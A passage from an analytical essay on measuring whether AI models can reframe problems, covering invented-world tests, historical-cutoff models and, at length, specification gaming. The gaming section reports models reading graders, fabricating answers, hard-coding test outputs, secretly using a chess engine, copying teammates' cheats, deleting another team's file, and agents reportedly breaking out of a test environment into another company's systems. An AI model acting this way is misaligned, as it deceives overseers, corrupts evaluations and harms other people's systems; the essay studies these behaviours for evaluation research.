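To test whether this change helped, they took vectors from correctly solved puzzles and inserted them early in the working on 100 others. At each mention of an action, they replaced the model's activity h with

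h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

where v was the vector from the solved puzzles, and rescaled the result to the original length. Accuracy rose, by as much as 10 points for some sets of names. Vectors averaged over all the sets helped most, which suggests that they captured the action itself rather than any one name. Random vectors also helped when the researchers inserted them in the model's early layers, perhaps because they disrupted the misleading meanings. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones.

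This is good causal evidence that a change of representation inside a model can help it solve a problem. However, the model QwQ was trained from showed a similar change when it only read QwQ's working, so the change does not require special training in reasoning. The prompt also gave the rules for every action, so QwQ had to learn new names for a fixed set of moves but did not have to question the goal or any constraint.

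Known puzzles were a problem here too, because QwQ recognised the original puzzle when the names were random strings and translated them directly. The researchers therefore left that set out of their vector analysis. To use this method on the lift problem, an evaluator would need access to the model's internal activity and a list of concepts to track, and a list based on lift maintenance might not include boredom.

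## Asking for discoveries the model has not seen

Puzzles are poor tests when their answers are in the training data. To test whether a model can make a large change in its assumptions, evaluators need problems whose answers it has not seen. Researchers have tried three ways of getting them: training a model only on text from before a breakthrough, putting an ordinary model in an invented world with unfamiliar laws, and setting problems that nobody has solved.

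### Stopping the clock in 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a language model trained on what people knew up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have since built models with historical cutoffs, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

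A careful version of such an Einstein test might go like this:

1. The developers hand over the system's design and training procedure. A panel of experts then chooses a breakthrough that the developers did not know about in advance.
2. The panel collects what people knew before the breakthrough and checks that the system has access to nothing later.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists faced at the time.
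4. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible then, the testers supply the result.
5. Experts compare the system's theory with the historical one. An equivalent or better theory passes.

It is hard to describe the problem fairly because the description can give away the new way of seeing it, as with the slow lift. A tester who asks why gravity feels like acceleration has told the model much of what Einstein had to notice for himself.

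Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's later thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which Hla considers close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

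The remark about pulses is weak evidence. Einstein's 1905 explanation gave each packet of light an energy of E = hf, where f is the light's frequency and h is a constant. This explains why dim blue light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. The reported phrase doesn't explain that, and a reader who knows the right answer can easily pick out a lucky sentence from many bad ones.

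### What a model from 1930 knows about Roosevelt

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases. Talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In one conversation the team published, it names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists his legislation.

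Later facts can reach the model in several ways. A library may record the wrong date for a document, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Talkie's chat training is another possible source, because it used two Claude models, one as a judge and one as a conversation partner. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie talked in bulleted lists.

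Success is hard to trust because later knowledge can leak into the training text. A modern editor's preface to a physics book from 1905 might summarise relativity in a paragraph, and a model that had read it could appear to make the discovery. Failure is easier to interpret, but it mostly reflects how weak these models are. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be several years behind the leading models of 2026.

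Talkie offers one small example of a model going beyond its training. Its training text predates the digital computer, but the team showed it a few Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs and slight changes to the examples. One example was a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, though the rest of the decoder was copied from the example.

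The team also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. An evaluator could use the same method to look for leaks by checking events that are much less surprising to the model than others from the same decade.

For a safety evaluator, the larger problem is that a historical test is run on a different model from the one due for release. It might show that a training method can produce reframing, but nobody can remove a century of knowledge from a finished model to run the test on it.

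### A world where pushing sets the speed

Invented worlds avoid this problem because an evaluator can use them with any existing model. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three such worlds.

| World | How it works | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration | 6 of 15 |
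| Aristotelian mechanics | Heavy things fall faster, and pushed things stop when the push ends | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second | 0 of 15 |

In the first world, a dropped stone falls at a steady pace. In three seconds it falls three times as far as in one second, whereas on Earth it would fall nine times as far. The models never saw the rule. They read 12 everyday descriptions, such as that a block moves at full speed from the instant someone starts to pull it, and then went through four stages:

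1. Propose a small set of rules that explains all the observations.
2. Rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Use them to make numerical predictions about new situations.
4. Review the earlier work for errors.

Each stage ran in a fresh session, and the model saw only its own earlier answers. Words such as "mass", "gravity" and "Newton" were banned, even in a sentence denying that they applied.

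A trial in the F = mv world passed only if the first three stages were correct and the rules were concise and well organised. This standard is reasonable for a test of theory-building, but it understates how often the models found the unfamiliar law. They passed the first stage in 11 of 15 trials. GPT-5.5 got all the physics right every time and failed three trials only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Only Gemini struggled to give up ordinary physics, bringing back F = ma in four of its five trials.

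In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size using ordinary physics. An evaluator who checked only whether a quantity rose or fell would have missed the errors in size. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani saw a similar failure to follow a changed assumption through.

The models also often failed to notice when they had slipped back. In each world, they reported no errors in their closing review in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one, and in the F = mv world the proportion was five out of six. A model's own statement that it has worked consistently within a new frame is therefore weak evidence that it has.

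Each model had only five trials in each world, so the differences between models could be partly luck. Claude and GPT models also served as judges, and a person settled their disagreements if these became too common. The judges were reliable in some worlds and less so in others.

The test requires a model to override strongly learned patterns, but it also gives a lot of help. Zhang acknowledges that the observations in the F = mv world already imply the rule, and the list of forbidden words strongly hints that ordinary physics won't work. Aristotle's mechanics isn't new to models either, since it appears often in their training data, usually as an example of a mistake.

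### Albert and its instruments

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to gather its own evidence. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built an agent called Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. Albert has three to six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this cycle until Albert submits a theory.

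Results varied a lot between worlds. Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world about cause and effect, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five laws in ecology, genetics or physics. Overall scores rose considerably across models released in the previous six months.

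These scores are generous because ARIA counted the best of three runs, so one lucky run could raise a score. It also did not penalize wrong laws, so a theory with three correct laws and twenty false ones would score the same as one with only the three correct laws. However, partly correct laws received no credit.

ARIA also set the task of mixing 40 base compounds into the best possible material with as few experiments as possible. This is exploration in Boden's sense, because the aim and the permitted moves never change. Letting Albert write code or remember good strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little. A tester interested in reframing should keep scores for searching among mixtures separate from scores for discovering laws, because a model may be good at one but not the other.

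The details of the five worlds remain secret to keep them out of training data, which is sensible but stops outsiders from checking what kind of change each law requires. If fire cooled things in one of the worlds, a model could still state the law using "fire" and "cool". The law would count as expansive rather than transformational novelty in the classification that Soros and colleagues describe, because it needs no new concept. An invented world could test for transformational novelty if its designers included something that no familiar concept describes.

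Secrecy doesn't prevent every leak. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

A system can also learn from a world without finding its laws. 张 describes work by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. This was a specialised model, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a language model like GPT-5.5, but it shows why an evaluator should ask for the law as well as the planet's next position.

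### A disproof in the plane

Testing a model on unsolved problems removes the worry that it has memorised the answers. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives most points four partners. Since each pair involves two points, this makes about 2n pairs. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives more. Each point can have partners five steps away along its row or column, or three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point far from the edge then has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. Some finer spacings give points still more partners. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the best grids.

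In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a counterexample, which the company verified with nine outside mathematicians. Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, calls this a real conceptual advance. He says the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than relying on simple brute force, but still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's breakthrough.

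If he is right, the disproof involved both recombination and a modest change of representation. New abstractions belong on the second step of the four-step scale of reframing because they change how the solver pictures the problem. There is less evidence for the third step, dropping an assumed constraint. Looking for a counterexample does mean setting aside any belief that the conjecture is true, but mathematicians routinely try both to prove and to disprove conjectures, and both options are obvious from the question. The goal did not change.

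Zhang makes the related point that the model worked within a framework people had supplied. They had stated the problem precisely, defined what would count as a solution and arranged to check it. The same is true of the AI systems that proved olympiad geometry problems. But this describes the task more than the model, because a model given a precise question to answer has no chance to show whether it could have asked a better one.

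Open problems have a great advantage as a test of novelty because a valid proof settles the value of the answer. Ritchie's ratios and the panels of judges lacked such a check. But each problem works only once, because its solution soon enters the training data. An evaluator also needs to know how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, and to see its drafts, since a polished proof may not show which abstractions came first or where they came from.

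### Solutions, laws and frameworks

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) offer a way to classify such results. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories and give examples by people and by AI systems.

- A new solution or capability, such as the transistor. AI examples include the prediction of protein structures and the weather.
- A new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. AI examples include a formula for the concentration of dark matter.
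- A new mathematical framework, such as calculus. For AI, the entry is a question mark.

The categories also apply to mathematics. Over the centuries people found many separate formulas for π. They later realised that many of these were special cases of continued fractions, and recently found a broader framework that covers these too. By this standard, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture looks like a new solution, although the new abstractions may prove useful elsewhere. Shalyt and colleagues note that a solution can grow in importance. For example, one solution of Einstein's equations revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood general relativity.

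The question mark could reflect what people have asked AI to do as much as what it can do. Shalyt and colleagues observe that early programs searched for explicit formulas. Many of the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, instead predict accurately without providing a theory. They attribute the shift to human incentives and practical choices. If developers reward correct predictions, models will have had little practice at inventing frameworks, and their record will be better evidence of propensity than of capability.

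They also note that human judges might not recognise a discovery at all if an AI system developed a kind of mathematics it couldn't explain to people. They suggest looking for a drop in the complexity of the system's predictive structure. This could be a useful warning sign, but ordinary improvements in efficiency might also cause such a drop.

### Can a language model jump?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the strongest claim that current models cannot reframe. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter. In it, a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and checks these against experience. Zahavy then uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference, which the slow lift can illustrate.

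- Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. If bored people complain about waiting, and people in this lobby are bored, they will complain.
- Induction finds a rule from cases and results. After visiting many dull lobbies and hearing many complaints, an inspector concludes that bored people complain about waiting.
- Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation. People complain even though the lift is quite fast, so perhaps they are bored.

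The argument is that neither deduction nor induction can account for general relativity. Before Einstein, Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion. Astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory's axioms either, because it starts from axioms.

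Einstein got his axioms by imagining what a falling person would feel, and so concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy argues that language models structurally cannot make this kind of jump because they have no physical experience to ground their symbols in. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions of 1915. It might also have found the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to discard nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed the theory by two years. And it might have detected the conflict between Maxwell's theory of light and Newton's absolute time, much as a program can flag faulty code.

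Machina Mirabilis's failure therefore doesn't support the argument. Hla gave the model the accelerating-lift thought experiment, which is the central part of the jump, and it still couldn't work out what followed. It was bad at the deduction, which Zahavy expects a modern model to manage.

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is evidence against part of the argument. Checking a counterexample is deduction, but someone has to think of it first, and there is no fixed procedure for finding it. If Mullainathan is right about the abstractions, a model made a small jump of its own without having a body. Zahavy limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, and allows that "the abstract landscape of formal systems" may take the place of experience in mathematics. But the jump itself is supposed to be necessary in every field, so a small one in mathematics is evidence against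 the idea that language models cannot jump at all.

The results from the invented worlds are also evidence against that claim. Zahavy says that finding a hidden rule from two to five examples requires an abductive leap, because there is too little data for statistics. By the same reasoning, finding F = mv from 12 sentences is at least partly abductive, and models did it in most trials. Albert came closer to learning by acting because it had to choose its own experiments, though its instruments were simulated and the laws were simple.

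The argument also generalizes from one case. Einstein's account of how he reached general relativity shows that a person can get there by imagining bodily sensations, but not that this is the only way. An AI system might find the same axioms by comparing many possible sets of premises, and an evaluator would still want to know if it did.

The remaining claim is narrower and concerns problems where nothing seems to be wrong. In the F = mv world, the observations contradict ordinary physics, so a model can tell that it needs another theory. Erdős's conjecture was a famous open question, so nobody had to notice that it was worth asking. Einstein, by contrast, questioned a theory that worked extremely well. None of the three designs has yet shown a model abandoning a successful framework unprompted, and only the historical test, in the form Hassabis proposed, is designed to test for this.

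### Searching papers for a revolution

If a model did change the concepts of a field, the change might show up in what people wrote afterwards. Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*, tried to detect five past changes of this kind from scientific papers. Their method works as follows:

1. Turn each paper into an embedding.
2. Write descriptions of ten concepts, one of which is the suspected revolution, and match papers to them. Discard papers that match none clearly.
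3. For each year, find the average position of each concept's papers and measure how spread out these averages are.
4. Remove the papers on one concept and measure the spread again. Call the difference Δ.
5. Compare Δ before and after a chosen year.

The score is

D = (average Δ after − average Δ before) / s

where s is the typical year-to-year variation in Δ. If removing a concept reduces the spread by 0.1 before the dividing year and by 0.5 after it, and s is 0.2, then D is 2. The researchers also repeated the calculation using the average distance between pairs of concepts, and ranked concepts by whichever score was larger in size. They chose the dividing year that gave the suspected revolution its highest score.

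| Suspected revolution | Landmark paper | Dividing year | Size of D | Rank among ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | 1905 | 1902 | 7.61 | 1 |
| Gödel's incompleteness theorems | 1931 | 1937 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Higgs mechanism | 1964 | 1959 | 14.57 | 1 |
| Deep learning | 2012 | 2011 | 3.13 | 1 |

The fifth case, the attention mechanism behind modern language models, ranked only fourth. The Higgs result was an artefact, because the concept's position before 1959 depended on a single unrelated paper about cosmic time. Without that paper, the Higgs mechanism fell to eighth place. Ntounis and colleagues acknowledge this and don't count the result as support.

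Special relativity is the main example, but the result rests on little data. Of 2,314 papers, only 62 clearly matched any concept, and 16 of those matched special relativity. Four of the ten concepts had no papers. The score held up when the researchers removed random papers or shuffled the labels, but removing one 1904 paper reduced it from 7.61 to 2.43. That paper proposed an alternative theory of electrodynamics, and the dividing year also comes before Einstein's paper. Each yearly reading includes papers from two years on either side, which makes the date imprecise, but the method may partly be detecting a growing interest in moving bodies.

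A more basic problem is that the score doesn't directly measure reorganisation. Each paper belongs to one concept and its embedding never changes, so removing the papers on relativity leaves the average position of every other concept where it was. If there are N concepts in a given year, the spread falls by

Δ = [N / (N − 1)] × ‖c − c̄‖²

where c is the position of the removed concept and c̄ is the average position of all of them. The result depends only on how far the concept lies from that average. The version based on pairs is similar, as it compares the concept's distance from the others with their distances from one another. A distant new topic could therefore get a high score even if it changed nothing about the older ones.

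The method also requires someone to name the revolution in advance and then wait years for papers to accumulate, so it could not serve as an early warning in its present form. An evaluator could try it on the notes an agent keeps during a long project, but the score still would not reliably distinguish adding a topic from rethinking one. For example, a building manager who started a thick file on lobby furniture and left the file on motors unchanged might score as highly as one who had rethought what the lifts were for.

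## Specification gaming as evidence of reframing

Long before language models existed, computer programs found solutions that their designers did not intend. The researchers who collected examples often called these solutions creative. If they were right, evaluators might learn something about a model's capacity to reframe problems by counting how often it games its instructions.

### Creatures that fell over

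*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by repeated mutation and selection. In the 1990s, for example, Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve ways of walking or crawling. Some instead grew into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. In another case, an evolutionary system had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the test checked only whether the output was in order. The repaired program returned an empty list, which the test counted as sorted.

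Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind discussed similar cases in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (2020). In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues argued that gaming and useful invention both come from the ability to find whatever scores well.

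These solutions surprised people, but they are weak evidence that the solver reframed anything. Sims assumed that a fast creature would walk, but that assumption was never part of the evolutionary process, so finding the towers didn't require dropping it. In Wiggins's terms, the towers were outside Sims's conceptual space, and nothing suggests that evolution had one. One tower also doesn't show that the same process would find an unexpected solution to a different problem.

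Collections of anecdotes also leave out the dull failures, so they can't show how often gaming happens. A recent successor, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has the same limitation. It contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, and a language model labelled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without complaint.

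### Old tricks and new readings of the goal

Language models often game tasks in ways that people already know. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked models to complete several small tasks, one of which had an empty instruction file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a word-guessing game in a folder, and some models searched for it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for solving a test task with information the tester did not intend to provide.

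Another of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests required a less direct step. The model acted as a customer service agent and had to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer could rate it. The researchers measured how much more often the model omitted the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. A model that omitted it 30% of the time for angry customers and 10% for friendly ones would score 20%. To game this task, a model has to connect a customer's mood with the likely rating and treat the link as optional.

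In all these cases, the solver replaces the intended goal, so they belong on the last step of the reframing scale. Their place on the scale doesn't show whether the solver invented the new goal.

| Case | What the solver pursued instead | Likely origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Falling tower | Speed by any means | Trial and error |
| Missing article | An answer in the right format | A common way to hide unfinished work |
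| Word game | The answer, from a file | One of the oldest ways to cheat in a test |
| Customer ratings | Good ratings instead of honest ones | Familiar from business, but the model had to see that it applied |

Sometimes it is unclear whether the solver replaced the goal at all. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The instructions described the exercise as a test of "your ability to play chess", but a chess engine was available. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra did not use the engine in any of the next five games.

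Astra may have treated the engine as part of its ability, as an accountant might treat a spreadsheet. It didn't mention the engine, which makes this less likely, though a model that treated the engine as an ordinary tool might not mention it either. The definition could have changed Astra's behaviour by clarifying the meaning or by making the rule harder to ignore. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about skill at reframing, because using a chess engine is an obvious way to win at chess.

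A familiar form of specification gaming can still do a lot of harm. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Looking for the answer key is the same idea as searching a folder for the secret word. The agents' ability to get into another company's systems was unusual, but evaluators already try to measure that ability with hacking tests.

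### Reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models in eight settings. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason better with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The second model gamed specifications more often in every pair. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The increase was smallest in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning.

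Reasoning training may have taught the models particular tricks for coding problems, or a habit of doing whatever passes the tests. This explanation fits the results better than a general improvement in reframing does. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others, and the models' reasoning training had included many coding problems. A general improvement would probably have increased gaming more evenly across settings.

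The researchers also chose exploits that need little skill, to compare the propensities of weak and strong models. Skill still made some difference, because before the extra training a few models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. More reasoning had a small effect. All the models in that comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.

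*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of its attempts at realistic data and programming tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their success rates were much closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%. The models' training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

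Among the 13 models Thaman tested, skill was a poor predictor of gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and never exploited a flaw on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 was second at 87.9% and exploited flaws in 11.8% of attempts. Success rate accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in gaming (a correlation of about 0.26), and with so few models, even that could be chance.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found the opposite relationship among Anthropic's reasoning models, which gamed programming problems less as their coding improved. Better models can solve more of a fixed set of problems without cheating, so Gabor and colleagues warn that newer models may game just as often on harder tasks.

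### The same models with different opportunities

Researchers can change how often models game a task without changing the models. *EvilGenie* includes nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers or contain mistakes. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected test answers into its program on four of the nine, but on only 0.7% of the 145 unambiguous problems.

Thaman made tasks harder but left the same loopholes open. The typical honest solution then took 23 actions instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited loopholes more often. In a separate comparison, Thaman closed loopholes by restricting access to files and checking work more strictly, and gaming fell sharply while success rates barely changed.

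In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and gave automatic failure as the penalty for cheating. Stricter instructions reduced cheating overall, but four models cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. This shows some flexibility, though the aim was still to find the answer without solving the challenge.

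Models can also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. A third of agents cheated when the record of their teammates' work was empty, and nearly all cheated when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

| What the researcher changed | Gaming before | Gaming after |
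|---|---|---|
| Made honest work harder (o3 only) | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Closed loopholes (13 models) | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Gave strict instructions against cheating (22 models) | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| Showed agents a teammate's accepted cheat (six models) | 33% | 94% |

An agent that copies a teammate's cheat hasn't reframed the problem, but it adds as much to the rate of specification gaming as the agent that thought of the cheat. A model also raises the rate when it repeats its own cheat. When Roth and colleagues let models remember earlier games, a model that had exploited a flaw once almost always did so again, so ten games won this way may involve only one discovery.

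If gaming reflected a general capacity to reframe, a model that often gamed one kind of task should tend to game others. Roth and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of flaw in 21 text games, including hidden answers and bugs in the game's code. Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden answers in 56.3% of runs, the most of any model, while GPT-5.4 never did. Yet the two models exploited the bugs about equally often, in 32% and 28% of runs. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero.

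Each model had only about 25 runs with the bugs, so random variation could hide a modest relationship. The bugs also differed in how easy they were to find. Even so, an evaluator could not have used how often a model read hidden answers to predict how often it would exploit bugs.

### A strong model with a low rate

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models tested.

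| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are very unlikely to measure reframing, because Gemini 3.8 Flash would then be almost 80 times as good at it as GPT-6.2 Astra. It is more likely that OpenAI has trained Astra not to cheat, or trained it on tasks with fewer loopholes.

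Some of the cheating required no invention. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

For a task with an exploitable flaw, the gaming rate g is the product of two probabilities:

g = n × u

Here n is the probability that the model notices an exploitable flaw, and u is the probability that it uses a flaw it has noticed. Suppose one model notices 90% of flaws and uses 1% of those, while another notices 30% and uses half of those. The first exploits 0.9% of all flaws and the second exploits 15%, even though the first notices flaws three times as often.

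Since u can't be more than 1, n must be at least as large as g. A high rate therefore shows that a model can find the flaws in that test, though they may be easy to find. It is almost impossible to infer what a model can find from a low rate. GPT-6.2 Astra could have gamed 0.8% of the time whether it noticed one flaw in a hundred or all of them. An evaluator who treated the rate as a novelty score would give the lowest score to a model whose ability to find flaws is unknown.

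People who rely on an agent still need to know how often it cheats, but the rate doesn't measure how serious the cheating is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in its own evaluations by looking for actions that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some instances. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that more capable models could cheat in more harmful and less noticeable ways, even if the rate stays the same.

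### Grading flaws by how hard they are to notice

Evaluators could try to measure n directly by planting flaws of increasing difficulty and recording the hardest one a model finds. Roth and colleagues did something similar with the word-guessing game. At level 0, they put the answer in the model's home folder and told the model where it was. At level 1, the model had to list the folder's contents to find it. At levels 2 to 4, they put it deeper among more distracting files, and at level 5 they also encrypted it and stored the key elsewhere. Each model played 30 times at each level.

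Gaming fell as the answer became harder to find. For Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, this fall is better evidence about propensity than about ability. Both models read the answer every time at level 0 and never at any higher level. Getting from level 0 to level 1 takes one simple command, which both could surely have used, so they probably didn't look.

To separate a model's ability to find flaws from its tendency to exploit them, an evaluator could ask it to report every way of scoring well without doing the task. The evaluator could then estimate that ability by fitting the logistic curve used in educational testing, with the level as the difficulty. Repeating the test without the request would show how often the model exploits flaws unprompted. A model that reported the level 4 answer as a way to score well in 90% of runs when asked, but read it in only 2% of runs otherwise, would be capable and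 restrained.

The levels would also have to differ in how much reframing they require. A file in a deeper folder takes longer to find, but finding it requires no change of assumptions. An evaluator should therefore keep the amount of searching constant and vary how far the flaw lies from the obvious way of seeing the task. In the slow-lift problem, one flaw might be in the lift's control software, another in the program that counts complaints, and a third in the rule about who may complain. Even a careful search of the lift alone would miss the second and third. Nobody appears to have built such a test.

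Planted flaws are useful because a program can detect when a model exploits them, without a human reader or a model judge. But this doesn't show why a model opened a file. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do so out of curiosity, and their instructions for the word game gave models access to the files and didn't forbid them to look.

A more serious problem is that, as in *EscapeBench*, a model gets no credit for finding something the designers didn't plan. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to realistic programming and command-line tasks, and tests whether instructions can prevent exploits they don't mention. The researchers still chose those exploits in advance, so someone would have to read a sample of the logs to find any others.

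### Rating the novelty of exploits

Evaluators could also rate how original each exploit is instead of counting exploits. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a panel gave the exploits an average novelty rating of 4.2 out of 10.

A novelty rating suits exploits better than most other outputs because an exploit must raise the task score to count. Random actions rarely do that, so this requirement excludes most of the noise that makes other novelty measures fail. A model that repeated a known exploit a hundred times would also get a low rating.

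Public collections of specification gaming examples, frozen at a set date, could serve as the reference set. Judges would ask whether an exploit relies on an idea already in the collection, even if the details differ. An unfamiliar exploit would be better evidence of reframing than a familiar one. However, the model might have learned it from a source the collection missed, or found it by trial and error, as with Sims's towers. To check for trial and error, the judges would need to see the model's earlier attempts.

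Such a rating would still require enough exploits to rate. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in less than 1% of Gray Swan's runs, so an evaluator would have to ask it for exploits to get a useful sample.

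## Novelty in automated research

An agent may do good research by changing the terms of a research question, although changing the terms of a test is usually cheating. AI companies now give agents a lot of research work, and the results show how much of it agents can do without reframing the question and whether novelty ratings help predict good research.

Research has roughly four stages: choosing a question, posing it, running the work and judging the result. In the block of flats example, someone chooses a question by deciding that complaints about the lift are worth studying. They pose it by deciding whether to study the lift's speed or the tenants' boredom. They run the work by fitting motors or mirrors and collecting data. They judge the result by deciding whether the tenants are better off and what to try next. Reframing happens mostly when the researcher poses the question, or poses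 it again after a poor result.

### Running the work

Agents have made the most progress in carrying out research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

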